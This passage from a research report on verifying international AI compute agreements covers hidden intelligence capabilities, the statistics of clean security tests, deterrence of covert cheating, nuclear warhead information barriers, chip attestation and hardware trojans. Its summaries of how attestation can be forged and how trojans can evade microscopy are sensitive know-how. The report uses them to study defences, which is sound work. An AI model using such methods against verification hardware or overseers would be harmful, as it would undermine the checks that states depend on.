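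This gives them the generator's next internal number, which lets them predict everything it produces. The generator dropped 16 bits from each output, but that left only about 65,000 possibilities to try. Anyone who didn't already know *e* would have had to solve a problem with no publicly known practical solution.

Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson demonstrated the back door in August 2007. They could show that such an *e* existed but not that anybody knew it. Testing the generator's output could not show whether anyone did, and NIST continued to approve the method. It was also part of FIPS 140-2, the usual American certification for such products. In September 2013, according to Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013), reports based on documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden indicated that the agency had tampered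 with standards, and NIST "strongly" advised against using Dual_EC. Physics World's *Standards lab overlooked spy agency's cryptography back door, say scientists* reported that many cryptographers believed the NSA probably knew how *P* and *Q* were related.

The documents that Snowden disclosed in 2013 also showed that the NSA had a programme costing $250 million a year to insert vulnerabilities into commercial systems and influence standards (Bernstein and Lange, 2016, *Failures in NIST's ECC standards*). Over four years that comes to $1 billion, RAND's upper limit for a single OC5 operation, although the NSA would have spread the money over many targets. An attacker with such a programme can try to get a flaw into the standards that the designers of a verification device follow, or into the parts they buy, rather than wait for them to make a mistake.

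### Why these cases are a poor sample

A secret method usually becomes public because somebody leaks it, open researchers also find it, or it has lost its value. The table would therefore omit methods that still work and that nobody has leaked or rediscovered, which are the ones a designer most needs to know about.

The sample may also be biased the other way. Agencies have little reason to announce that they learned something from an academic journal, so the public is more likely to hear about cases where they were ahead of academics than cases where they were behind. Outsiders cannot tell which bias is larger.

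Some cases may never become public. The Swiss committee found that the country's intelligence service had destroyed correspondence with foreign partner services between 2011 and 2014. Disclosures can also be incomplete. After Coppersmith revealed what IBM had known, Adi Shamir challenged him to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES since. Schneier reports in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* that Coppersmith chose to remain silent.

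All five cases involve the United States and European countries, where leakers, journalists and parliamentary committees reveal some secrets. The cases are much less informative about China or Russia.

We also can't infer the size of today's gaps from past ones. Open researchers took about 15 years to catch up on differential cryptanalysis, but when IBM designed DES, hardly anyone outside government and a few companies worked on ciphers. Thousands of academics do now, which has probably reduced the agencies' lead in that field. But an AI data centre contains processors with billions of transistors, optical links, power supplies and cooling systems. The agencies may have a small lead in cipher design and a large one in tampering with chips, so a single number of years can't describe their overall lead.

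The uncertainty is especially large for *side channels*, which are unintended physical paths, such as radio emissions or power use, that leak information from a system. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a full design for checking AI data centres. Cankaya expects published work on securing them against side channels to be "just the tip of the iceberg". This is a reasonable guess given the history, but he does not estimate how much work remains unpublished, and an outsider could hardly do so.

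### Defences are secret too

The DES case also shows how secrecy can hide a good defence. For about 20 years, the people who knew why the cipher was strong couldn't explain it to the people who used it. Experts with security clearances are often in the same position today. They may be able to warn the designers of a verification scheme that a certain seal or sensor won't work, but not describe the attack that defeats it. The designers then have to accept or reject the warning without knowing the reasons for it. A rival state has more reason to be suspicious and is unlikely to accept the warning.

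Outsiders can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. They might spend years on a problem that a weapons laboratory has already solved, or abandon a scheme because they don't know that a defence exists. Even a defence on open sale can be hard to judge. Companies sell power-line filters that meet the NSA's limits, but those limits are classified, and the public can't learn which attacks they are meant to stop.

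Secrecy also affects the lists of open problems that guide researchers. Baker and colleagues list selected research challenges for chip security features, network taps and analog sensors, but none for whistleblower programmes, interviews or national intelligence. They attribute this partly to their research being unclassified and partly to how they filtered the list, so these last three layers may still have unsolved problems. States could also start these layers soonest, so a first agreement might depend most on the methods that outsiders are least able to assess.

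### What a clean test is worth

Suppose that a team of testers attacks a new monitoring device for six months and finds nothing. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the device has a serious flaw, and let *d* be the probability that the testers would find such a flaw if it existed. A clean result can come about in two ways. Either there is a flaw and the testers missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*), or there is no flaw, which has probability 1 − *p*. The probability of a flaw after a clean test is therefore:

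*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.6, the result is 0.29. If *d* is only 0.1, the result is 0.47, so six months of work has barely reduced the estimated risk. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real verification device. Both teams would report that they had found nothing, and the value of that report depends almost entirely on *d*.

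Outsiders can measure part of *d*. The organisers can plant flaws in a copy of the device and count how many the testers find, but they can plant only the kinds of flaws they know about. In 1980, nobody in open research would have thought to plant a weakness to differential cryptanalysis, and an open team would not have looked for one. To measure the rest of *d*, an outsider would need to know what share of exploitable flaws depends on unpublished techniques. An intelligence agency has a better idea of this, although it doesn't know all of its rival's secrets.

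Repeating the test has limited value because open teams can all miss the same flaw. Suppose that there is a 50% chance of a flaw, and that any flaw is equally likely to be of an ordinary kind, which an open team finds 60% of the time, or of a kind that depends on a secret technique, which an open team never finds. On average, a team then has a 30% chance of finding a flaw that exists. Ten clean tests almost rule out the ordinary kind but provide no evidence against the secret kind, so the probability of a flaw falls only to about 33%, and another hundred open tests would leave it there. If each test instead had an independent 30% chance of finding the flaw, ten clean tests would reduce the probability to less than 3%.

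A flaw is dangerous only if the attacker can find it. The flaws that remain after open testing are disproportionately those that take secret knowledge to find, and states are the most likely to have that knowledge.

### Limits that apply to every attacker

One response is to rely on facts that hold however skilled the attacker is. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes little about the most advanced attackers except that the laws of physics bind them. How much data a signal can carry per second depends on its range of frequencies and its strength relative to background noise. If the Verifier can limit all hidden channels out of a server room to a combined 5,000 bits per second, moving a 70-gigabyte model through them takes more than three years, whatever secret techniques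 the attacker has.

It is hard to show that the Verifier has covered every channel. MIRI lists seven kinds of channel and argues that the number is finite, but admits that this is a strong claim that others should try to refute. Researchers have found some surprising channels within the known kinds. In 2013, a team extracted encryption keys from the faint sounds a computer made while calculating. In 2020, another team pointed a telescope at a hanging light bulb and recovered a conversation from the bulb's vibrations. Any list would have included sound and light, but few people would have expected a light bulb to reveal a conversation.

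Physics also offers limited protection against new mathematics. An ordinary computer would need more energy to try every 256-bit key than the sun will ever give off. But a cleverer method might not need to try every key, and no physical law rules out such a method. Confidence in the hashes and signatures in a verification scheme rests on many capable people having looked for one without success. This is again a clean test with an unknown *d*, though it has had far more testers than any inspection device will have.

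Mathematical proofs like the one for seL4 rule out whole classes of flaws no matter what the attacker knows. Secret knowledge then helps the attacker only in breaking the proof's assumptions, most of which are about hardware.

Another response is to assume the worst about particular parts of the system. Assuming the worst about every part doesn't help anyone choose a design, since an attacker who can do anything will defeat them all. The bandwidth argument in the previous section relies only on the cable, so it holds even if the attacker controls every computer in the room. Similarly, in Cankaya's design, each state treats every processor it did not make as untrusted, even after inspecting it.

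This caution takes time and money, and delay has its own risks. A state that rejects every imperfect scheme leaves its rival unchecked. It is therefore sensible to compare the risks of a particular scheme with the risks of having no agreement.

### Official testers and open contests

Government testers know some of the techniques that open researchers lack, so their *d* should be higher. But their findings will persuade only people who trust them. The NSA's record with DES and Dual_EC gives a foreign government reason to doubt that the agency would report every flaw it found. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) also observes that nations do not necessarily trust the developer of a cryptographic standard.

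The formula can include this distrust. Suppose that American testers would find a flaw with probability 0.6, but China believes they would report only half of the flaws they found. For China, the chance of hearing about an existing flaw is then 0.3. A clean American report lowers China's estimate of the probability that a flaw exists from 50% to 41%. If China trusted the testers completely, the same report would lower it to 29%. If China thinks they would conceal every flaw, the report has no effect.

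Each state could instead have its own agencies test the equipment. Neither would then have to believe the other or explain its methods, and the agreement could go ahead once both were satisfied. But the testers would also learn how to defeat the equipment, and either side could keep a useful flaw to itself. Other countries and the public would have to take the result on trust. A government that had lost interest in the agreement could cite secret test results as a reason to leave it.

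Reports of flaws are easier to share than reports that there are none. If Chinese testers break a device and show how, American engineers can repeat the attack whether or not they trust the testers.

Open contests take advantage of this, since anyone can enter and everyone can check a successful attack. When the United States replaced DES, NIST held an international competition in which cryptographers attacked one another's designs for several years, and it chose a cipher by two Belgians. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar NIST contest for verification technology, and suggest that companies and intelligence agencies also try to break the technology.

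A later NIST contest shows that a long clean record can be weak evidence of security. SIKE, an encryption method meant to resist quantum computers, was submitted in 2017 and was still under consideration in July 2022. That month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru released their paper. *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* describes an attack that broke one version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. The contest worked, in that it exposed the flaw before NIST standardised the method, but anyone who had relied on SIKE after four years of public scrutiny would have been wrong.

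Verification hardware is harder to test in a public contest than a cipher is. A contestant needs a physical copy and perhaps an expensive laboratory, and may damage the device while studying it. An intelligence agency could also enter the contest, find a flaw and keep it secret. And contestants can test only the copies they are given, which may differ from the devices later installed in data centres.

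### Deterring a state that wants to stay hidden

The approaches so far try to make attacks fail, but it may be enough to make them too risky. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell studied an opponent who is willing to cheat but not to be caught. A protocol can meet their definition of security without preventing all cheating, as long as the honest side catches any cheating with at least some stated probability.

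Applied to states, the model gives a simple rule. If *G* is the expected gain from cheating, *q* the probability of detection and *C* the penalty, then a covert adversary cheats only if:

*G* > *q* × *C*

If the gain is worth 10 units and the penalty is 50, a detection probability above 20% is enough to deter. A system that let a spy through 79% of the time would therefore be adequate here, though far below ordinary security standards. Cankaya bases his design on the fact that a covert adversary loses after being caught once, whereas a defender who guards a secret loses after one successful break-in.

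Secrecy can also help deter cheating, because a Prover planning to cheat doesn't know everything the Verifier's agencies can detect. MIRI suggests exploiting this by telling the Prover the sensors' minimum sensitivity but not their actual sensitivity.

An attacker can reduce this uncertainty by practising. A state could build copies of the monitoring equipment, test attacks on them in its own laboratory, and use only those that never set off an alarm. Suppose it devises 100 attacks and the equipment would detect 95 of them. If it chose one at random, it would face a 95% chance of being caught, but after practising it could choose from the other five and might face almost no risk. The relevant *q* is therefore the probability of detecting the best attack the Prover has found, which the Prover may know better than the Verifier does.

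Cankaya raises this problem and replies that the attack would still have to get past every layer of defence at once, each time the Prover used it, and that open testing might have found the same flaw. The reply is strongest for defences that a copy can't reproduce, such as unannounced inspections and random choices about which records to check. It is weaker for secret sensor settings, because Cankaya's design lets both sides check that the sensors behave as specified. A Prover that can examine a sensor closely enough to be sure it isn't a spying device can probably measure its sensitivity too.

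Repeated cheating adds risk only if each attempt brings a new chance of detection. With an independent 1% chance of detection each day, a Prover that cheated for a year would have about a 97% chance of being caught. But if it had found a flaw that worked every time, cheating for a year would be hardly riskier than cheating for a day.

Detection also has to lead to a penalty. A failed check may be due to cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that changed a bit in memory. If the equipment flags 90% of violations but the Prover can pass off two-thirds of those as malfunctions, the effective *q* is 30%. A commenter on Cankaya's draft added that a patient cheater could hide among false alarms until the Verifier learned to ignore them.

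Even certain detection (*q* = 1) won't deter a state if *G* is greater than *C*. A state might judge the gain to be that large if it believed that a secret AI project would give it a decisive military advantage before anyone could respond.

The model also fits theft by the Verifier less well than cheating by the Prover. A Verifier that copies an AI model's weights benefits at once, and the Prover can't take the weights back. Cankaya accepts small leaks from the Prover's servers but says there is practically no tolerance for leaks to the Verifier. The penalty for espionage may also be small or fall on someone else. In the Crypto AG affair, the Swiss government suspended the general export licences of the successor companies but had no such power over the CIA. The parliamentary committee considered the suspension unjustified.

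### Whether AI narrows the gap

AI systems can now search software for flaws at a scale human testers never could. Hacktron, a small firm, broke into OpenAI using an AI made by one of OpenAI's competitors.

AI could help outsiders catch up. If a product has 100 serious flaws, open testers without AI might find 10 of them and a state 30, including the same 10. Once the developers fix everything the open testers report, the state still has 20 flaws to use. With AI, open testers might find 90 and the state 95, which leaves the state with only five. These numbers are again illustrative, but better tools for everyone can shrink a state's advantage even if the state still has the best ones.

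The calculation assumes that developers fix what the testers find. If AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, a growing number of known flaws stay open to attack. A shared verification device would be especially slow to fix, because both states must examine every update. A state may also have stronger models than the public, and it can run them privately against copies of the device. AI helps outsiders most with software they can read, and less with chips and sensors, where finding a flaw may require rare equipment or an unpublished design.

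In factoring large numbers, for example, public results can lag behind what is feasible. An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who can recover the primes can work out the private key. Researchers measure progress on a public list of challenge numbers. In February 2020, Fabrice Boudot and colleagues used CADO-NFS, a free program, to factor an 829-bit number from the list. The work would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years.

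A state with 100,000 cores could in principle have done the same work in secret in about ten days. A public result like this sets a minimum for what outsiders should assume a state can do, but not a maximum. AI that writes code should make such work easier for both outsiders and states.

By the usual formula for the best published factoring method, leaving out its smaller terms, breaking a 1,024-bit key takes roughly 200 times as much work as factoring the 829-bit number. A state with a million cores would need a little over six months. A 2,048-bit key takes about 230 billion times as much work as the 829-bit number. Better engineering alone is unlikely to make breaking it practical, but a new mathematical method might, and AI could help a state find one. For now, the designers of a verification system can add a large margin of safety by using longer keys, but they have no equally simple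 way to do this for a chip, where one hidden change could be enough to defeat it.

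## Can rivals trust the same device?

The simplest verification scheme would use a single device in the Prover's data centre that both states trust. The device would read whatever it needed and output a result that neither side disputed. Without a shared device, each side needs its own equipment, and the two need a way to settle disagreements over their results. Designers therefore have to decide early whether a shared device is realistic. Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on this question since the late 1980s, for measurements far simpler than those an AI agreement would need.

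### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Treaties between the United States and Russia have mostly limited missiles and bombers, which inspectors can count without learning how the warheads work. No treaty has let inspectors confirm that a rival's warheads are real, as MIT News' *A novel approach to a longstanding challenge in nuclear arms control* explains. A treaty on dismantling warheads would need that check, because otherwise a state could hand over fakes and keep its real weapons.

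The plutonium and uranium in a warhead emit radiation that helps to identify them. But a detailed measurement of that radiation would also reveal the amount and arrangement of each material, information that nuclear states guard closely.

An *information barrier* is equipment that measures something secret and shows inspectors only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. It usually consists of a radiation detector, a computer and a few lights. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) describe it as the traditional substitute for a third party that both sides trust.

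*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) defines two tests that the equipment has to pass. The host, who owns the warhead, *certifies* the device by confirming that no secret can leak from it, even during a malfunction. The inspector *authenticates* it by confirming that the result comes from a real measurement and that the host can't change it with a hidden switch. In an AI agreement, the Prover would certify the device and the Verifier would authenticate it.

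It is fairly easy to build a device that one side can trust. A host that builds the device itself can be confident that it won't leak secrets. But a host that owns the warhead, builds the device and controls the room can also make the light turn green whenever it likes, as Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) points out. If the inspector builds the device instead, the host has to let a rival's electronics measure its warhead.

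The inspector would also like to take the device away and examine it after the inspection, but by then it has handled secret data, so the host has good reason to refuse. Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that no device had ever satisfied both sides at once.

### What the laboratories built

Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* reviews two ways a device can recognise a warhead. It can check *attributes*, such as whether the object contains at least an agreed amount of plutonium. Or it can compare the object with a *template*, a measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because inspectors picked it at random from a deployed missile. Template devices can use simpler detectors and finish in minutes instead of hours, but somebody has to store the template, which is secret.

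The main prototypes that Kütt and Glaser compare differ widely in their electronics:

| Device | Developers | What it checks | Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Brookhaven National Laboratory, from the late 1980s | Attributes | An Intel 186 processor and a reprogrammable chip |
| AMS/IB | American researchers, for a project with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency | Six attributes | Four computers for the detectors and a fifth to combine their data |
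| TRIS | Sandia National Laboratories | A template | Two computers in a tamper-proof enclosure |
| UK–Norway Initiative, second prototype | Britain and Norway, from 2007 | The ratio of two plutonium isotopes | A modern 8-bit microcontroller |
| IBX II | Kütt and Glaser, 2019 | A template | An Apple IIe from the early 1980s |

The measurements themselves work well. TRIS was developed from a system that Pantex, an American weapons plant, has used since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in closed containers. TRIS can recognise a core from gamma-ray counts in only 16 energy bands.

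Authentication has been much harder. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, report that nobody had yet authenticated an information barrier. The United States once certified one for use on a classified object in front of Russian visitors, but the visitors had no way to authenticate it and had to take the result on trust.

The UK–Norway Initiative was the first such project to include a state without nuclear weapons. The team's first prototype detected cobalt-60, a substitute for the radioactive material in a weapon, and the second measured plutonium. The team published the software and circuit diagrams, so anyone can look for mistakes in the design. But publication doesn't show that a particular device matches the design, and the device's central microcontroller is a commercial part.

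American and Russian laboratories also worked on a "trusted processor" for information barriers. Sandia built one, and VNIITF, a Russian weapons laboratory, evaluated it. VNIITF then began developing its own, according to *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007). The paper, which has a Sandia co-author, presents the Russian processor as the next step in a shared technology. VNIITF's work on its own processor would also make sense if neither laboratory wanted to rely on the other's chip.

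Sandia has continued the work. In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, Helguero and Hammon suggest supplying the hardware separately from the firmware, the built-in software that runs it, so that a supplier of one would have less control over the whole device.

### Very old chips, and no chips

Kütt and Glaser tried to make authentication easier by using a processor so simple that people can inspect all of it. Their chip, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502, worked out its complete circuit and rebuilt it from separate transistors.

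An old chip is also easier to trust, because somebody making it in about 1980 could hardly have hidden a back door for defeating a warhead inspection that nobody had yet designed. This applies only to chips that are really that old. Manufacturers still make the 6502, so the inspector would have to establish when a particular one was made.

The device records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them into 12 energy bands. It then compares the count in each band, *M*, with the template's count, *T*:

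χ² = Σ (*M* − *T*)² / *T*

A small total means that the object resembles the template. Glaser and colleagues counted any total up to 30 as a pass, a limit that a genuine object would exceed about once in 1,000 measurements. They measured a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball 100 times, and it passed every time.

They also found a way to store the template without electronics. The host punches the 12 numbers into a card, together with 208 extra bits that it chooses, and the device displays a hash of the whole card. The hash serves as a commitment, so the inspector can confirm at every later inspection that the host is using the same card, without learning what is on it.

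In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) went further and used no digital processors or software. They built their device from about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or cut open.

The method sends pulses of neutrons through the object. Different isotopes absorb neutrons of different energies, and faster neutrons reach the detector sooner, so counting arrivals in a particular window of time shows how strongly the object absorbs neutrons of a particular energy. A capacitor charges at a steady rate after each pulse, so its voltage serves as a clock. During the agreed window, the circuit counts neutrons and displays the total on a row of lights. At all other times, it sends the detector's signal to ground so that nothing can record it.

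The device distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium, which the team used as a fake warhead component. The detector's raw signal reaches only 15 of the circuit's components, so the host has to examine those most carefully. Because even the two permitted counts could reveal something about a warhead, the team put a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam to disguise the counts.

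Authentication is unfinished even here. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could tamper with a component in the factory or during shipping. They don't specify how the two sides should inspect the parts, and they leave the detector, power supply and cables for later work.

### Where the warning about electronics comes from

This history is central to Cankaya's argument against shared AI chips. His paper, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, quotes a claim from "one review" that there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". The claim would matter a lot if it summarised decades of evidence.

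Cankaya links to *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016), a research paper, not a review. It proposes checking warheads with a method that protects their secrets without electronics or software, so Kemp and colleagues had a reason to stress the weaknesses of electronics. In simulations, the method identified a standard set of fakes more than 99.9% of the time using two 21-second measurements.

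The sentence is therefore less authoritative than the word "review" suggests, but other work supports it. Kütt and Glaser, from a different research group, found no widely accepted device after almost thirty years of work. Ten years after Kemp's paper, Kowitt and colleagues still held that inspectors can't rule out hidden circuits among millions of transistors about 50 nanometres across. However, Danagoulian is an author of that paper too, and each of these groups is promoting an alternative to modern electronics.

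Formal proofs like seL4's cover software and assume the hardware works correctly. The sentence is about the complete system, including hardware, and says that no method of proof has been accepted for it. It doesn't say that such a method is impossible or that inspection is useless.

### The security features of AI chips

A shared device that reran AI computations would have to use modern chips, because the old 6502 is far too slow. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 100 billion multiplications to produce one token (a word or part of a word). At a million clock ticks per second and about 100 ticks per multiplication, a 6502 would take nearly four months per token, even if it had enough memory.

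Some chips already have features meant to show what they are running, and Baker and colleagues base their first layer of evidence on these features. Under the deployment rule described earlier, for example, the Prover wants to show that a server is running M, the approved model.

1. The company that designs the chip gives each one a secret key. It also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
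2. When the server starts, a small program fixed in the chip checks that the company has signed the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on. This is *secure boot*.
3. As each program loads, the chip records its hash. It can do the same for M's weights.
4. The Verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs this number together with the hashes. The signed statement is an *attestation*, and the random number prevents the Prover from reusing an old one.
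5. The Verifier checks the chip's signature and the company's certificate, then compares the hashes with those of the approved software and the committed weights.
6. While M runs, the hardware keeps the server's owner from reading or altering the program and its data. This is *confidential computing*, and it stops the Prover from swapping the model after the check.

Written out, the Verifier receives two signed statements. Let *K* be the chip's public key, *k* its secret key, *n* the random number and *h* the hashes:

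certificate = Sign<sub>company</sub>(*K*)

attestation = Sign<sub>*k*</sub>(*n* ‖ *h*)

Suppose the company is willing to cheat. It generates a new pair of keys, *k′* and *K′*, and signs a certificate for *K′*. An ordinary computer that holds *k′* can then sign any hashes the Prover chooses. Both signatures are valid, and the Verifier cannot tell mathematically that the chip does not exist.

The Verifier depends on several other parties as well:

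| Party | What the Verifier needs from it | What it could do if it were dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Honest certificates and firmware | Certify a fake chip, or sign firmware that reports false hashes |
| Chip factory | Chips that match the design | Add a hidden circuit, or copy secret keys if it handles them |
| Maker of the server's main processor | Protection for the programs that control the AI chip | Sign false attestations for its own processor |
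| Software developer | Code that does what it should | Hide a back door in code that both sides then approve |
| Data-centre owner | Hardware that nobody has opened or altered | Take the server apart and attack the chips directly |

Ordinary customers can accept this arrangement. A bank that rents servers may worry about the data centre's staff, but it has little reason to think that the chip designer would forge a certificate to deceive it. But in an agreement between states, the Prover includes the state's companies. When China checks an American data centre full of NVIDIA chips, it must trust a signature from NVIDIA, which is on the side being checked. The United States has the same problem when it checks a Chinese data centre that uses Huawei chips.

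Using chips from the Verifier's side also poses a problem, because the Prover then has to worry about leaks. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back-door risks in its H20 chips, which the company had designed for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors, but a state that can't fully inspect the chips can't confirm this.

The Prover owns the data centre, which is a particular difficulty because it gives the Prover physical access to the servers. In 2025, academic researchers showed that attackers with such access could defeat confidential computing on widely used processors.

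Attestation also covers only the chips that take part, so it can't rule out an untested model running on other chips. Even on participating chips, a hash identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does, so somebody has to read the code to find out. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem, because the Prover may have written the code to mislead.

### Adding a security processor

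If the security features of existing chips aren't trustworthy enough, the states could design new ones together. The best-known proposal is FlexHEG, short for *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*. It would add a processor beside each AI chip to monitor how the chip is used, and enclose both to protect them from tampering. Baker and colleagues group it with network taps because it would intercept the data passing between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists the related idea of building small monitoring chips into the AI chip's memory.

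The monitoring processor is attractive because it can be much simpler than the AI chip. NVIDIA has commercial reasons to keep its AI chip designs secret and to change them every year or two. The monitoring processor could have a published design that stays the same for many years, so both states could examine it and perhaps prove parts of it correct.

"Flexible" in the name means that if the agreement changed, the states could install new rules as software instead of replacing the hardware. Anyone able to approve an update could also change what the processor reports, so the processor should accept only software that both states have signed. This would stop either state from changing the software alone, but it would not protect against a change made in the factory.

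If the processor could also switch off the AI chip, a rival that gained control of the processor could disable a country's data centres. Baker and colleagues recommend particular caution with equipment that both monitors and enforces, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

The hardware would also take time to arrive, and the chips already in data centres would need replacing or upgrading. Even after the states had agreed on a design, each would want to know whether the processors that came out of the factory matched it.

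### Looking for trojans in finished chips

A hardware trojan is a malicious change hidden in a chip. It might leak a key, or give one program control over all the others when a particular signal arrives. Software updates can't remove it. Most companies that design chips send their layout files to a separate manufacturer, so a dishonest factory employee, or a spy who intercepts the files, could make the change without the designer knowing.

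Running the chip and watching for odd behaviour is unlikely to reveal a well-made trojan. The trojan might, for example, activate only when the chip receives one particular 64-bit number. There are about 18 billion billion such numbers, and trying all of them at a billion per second would take 585 years.

Testers can do better by concentrating on events that rarely happen in normal use, since an attacker would probably choose one of those as the trigger. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write test programs for commercial processors whose internal design the buyer can't see. The model learned from one open-source processor which events were rare, then wrote programs to set them off in two others. The programs activated more than 80% of the rarest events. This result is useful, but it doesn't measure how many trojans the tests would find, and a trojan might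 wait for several rare events in sequence.

The alternative is to look at the circuit. Laboratories grind a chip down, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the images with the design. This destroys the chip, so they can examine only a sample of the chips.

Sampling itself is not a great obstacle. In the data centre with 200,000 chips, suppose that the Prover has tampered with 5,000 of them, or 2.5%. If the Verifier picks 120 chips at random, the chance that it picks at least one altered chip is:

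1 − 0.975<sup>120</sup> ≈ 95%

A change in the factory's master pattern would appear in every chip, so a single sample would contain it. It is harder to know whether the laboratory would recognise an altered chip under the microscope.

In 2023, Puschner and colleagues tested whether differences between a chip and its design files can be detected. They used four chips from successive manufacturing generations, with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. One team altered the design files in 40 places so that they no longer quite matched the chips, and a second team searched for the differences. The second team found 37 of the 40 and missed three, all in the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million *standard cells*, the small ready-made circuits from which designers assemble a chip.

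Finding 37 of 40 changes is impressive, and one false alarm for every 3,000 cells is manageable on a small chip. On an AI chip with 10 billion cells, though, the same rate would produce more than three million false alarms, and an analyst or a better program would have to resolve each one. All the misses and most of the false alarms came from the 28-nanometre chip, and NVIDIA's Blackwell chips use a much finer process.

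Better microscopes would help if the misses came from blurred images, but sharper images of the same kind might not help if the original and substituted cells really looked alike. To find out which was the cause, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 2023 images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. They averaged many pictures of each type of cell to remove noise, then compared the positions of the tiny vertical connections inside.

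Their method found every change from the 2023 test and gave fewer false alarms on three of the four chips, so blurring was part of the problem. But they also found pairs of cells in all four generations that did different jobs but looked the same or almost the same. Most were logical opposites, such as an XOR cell, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR cell, which outputs 1 when they match. The team calls such pairs *invisible inversions*. The 28-nanometre chip had markedly more look-alike cells than the others.

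The 2023 team had not chosen its substitutions to exploit these pairs, so its result of 37 out of 40 shows how well inspection works against a fairly careless attacker. Dorschel and colleagues designed a more careful attack, swapping look-alike cells in an open-source processor to create a back door that gives an ordinary program privileges it shouldn't have. Inspectors using images like those from 2023 would not see it.

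Designers can block this particular attack by leaving the look-alike cells, which can be identified in advance, out of chips for sensitive uses. The team expects this to have minimal effect on chip size and speed. This defense is useful for a jointly designed security processor, but it does little for AI chips already in use, whose designers had no reason to avoid those cells.

An attacker who controls the whole factory could also add a trojan without changing the chip's layout. Researchers have shown that it is enough to change the *dopants*, the traces of other elements that determine how a transistor behaves. Dorschel and colleagues note that some microscope techniques can make dopants visible, though they expect it to be costly and difficult to get good images of an entire chip that way. Cankaya's claim that such a trojan is nearly impossible to detect even with electron microscopy is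 therefore a little too strong.

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed defences from chip design to manufacture and found that no single technique gives enough protection. They recommend combining several and concentrating effort on the chips where a successful attack would do the most damage. They also propose neutral organisations to check factories, and ways for companies to share data without exposing trade secrets. The survey aims to make trust in hardware measurable, but nobody has yet measured how well a combination of these defences would work against a state.

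### Should states keep trying?

Researchers disagree about what to do next. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful, arguing that states could verify rules on AI data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and send the sensitive analysis to a separate data centre that both sides had verified. Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop open, highly vetted designs for secure boot and confidential computing, and a reliable way to check a scanned chip against its design.

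Supporters of shared chips can rely on several imperfect checks. An attacker would have to change a published design without either state noticing, get the change past microscopes and tests, and do so in a batch from which either state might pick samples. A trojan is also physical evidence that the attacker can't delete if the other side finds it, and a covert adversary has to take that risk into account. Crypto AG shows the limits of this deterrence, since the company sold rigged machines for decades despite repeated suspicions. But its customers couldn't take part in the design, and few could have examined a machine as thoroughly as the United States or China could examine a chip.

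Cankaya recommends that researchers "strongly" lower the priority of general-purpose processors and AI chips that two rival states can both trust. He argues that top-class attackers are extremely inventive, that it is hard to prove a chip contains no trojan, and that even a state securing chips for its own use needs years and expensive infrastructure. A trustworthy processor would not be enough either, because a network tap on an optical cable also needs a sophisticated chip to turn light into bits, and the states would have to trust that chip too.

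In his alternative, each state relies only on processors it made itself, and the two sets of equipment check each other's results. Both sides need to trust only simple parts without any logic, such as a splitter that copies the light in an optical fibre. An inspector can examine the fused glass of a basic splitter under a microscope.

The nuclear record supports Cankaya, though less strongly than he suggests. After thirty years, laboratories with large budgets and direct access to weapons still had no digital device that both sides accepted, even for comparing a dozen or so numbers. But politics is part of the reason, since the laboratories had no deadline, no treaty required them to finish a device, and no government needed one.

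A few numbers can reveal something important about a warhead, whereas a thief needs billions of numbers to copy an AI model. The Prover in an AI agreement could therefore tolerate a small leak that would be unacceptable in a warhead inspection, as long as it kept its encryption keys and code away from the leak. That makes certification easier, but authentication is harder because the equipment needs modern chips, which nobody can examine as completely as a 6502 or a board with 500 parts.

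Cankaya's approach would also be quicker to put in place. States that wanted an agreement in the next few years would have to monitor the chips they already have, because they couldn't wait for a joint design, a factory that both sides accept and a new generation of AI chips. Separate devices have drawbacks, including duplicate equipment and disputes when the results differ, but they avoid the unsolved problem of building one device that both sides trust.

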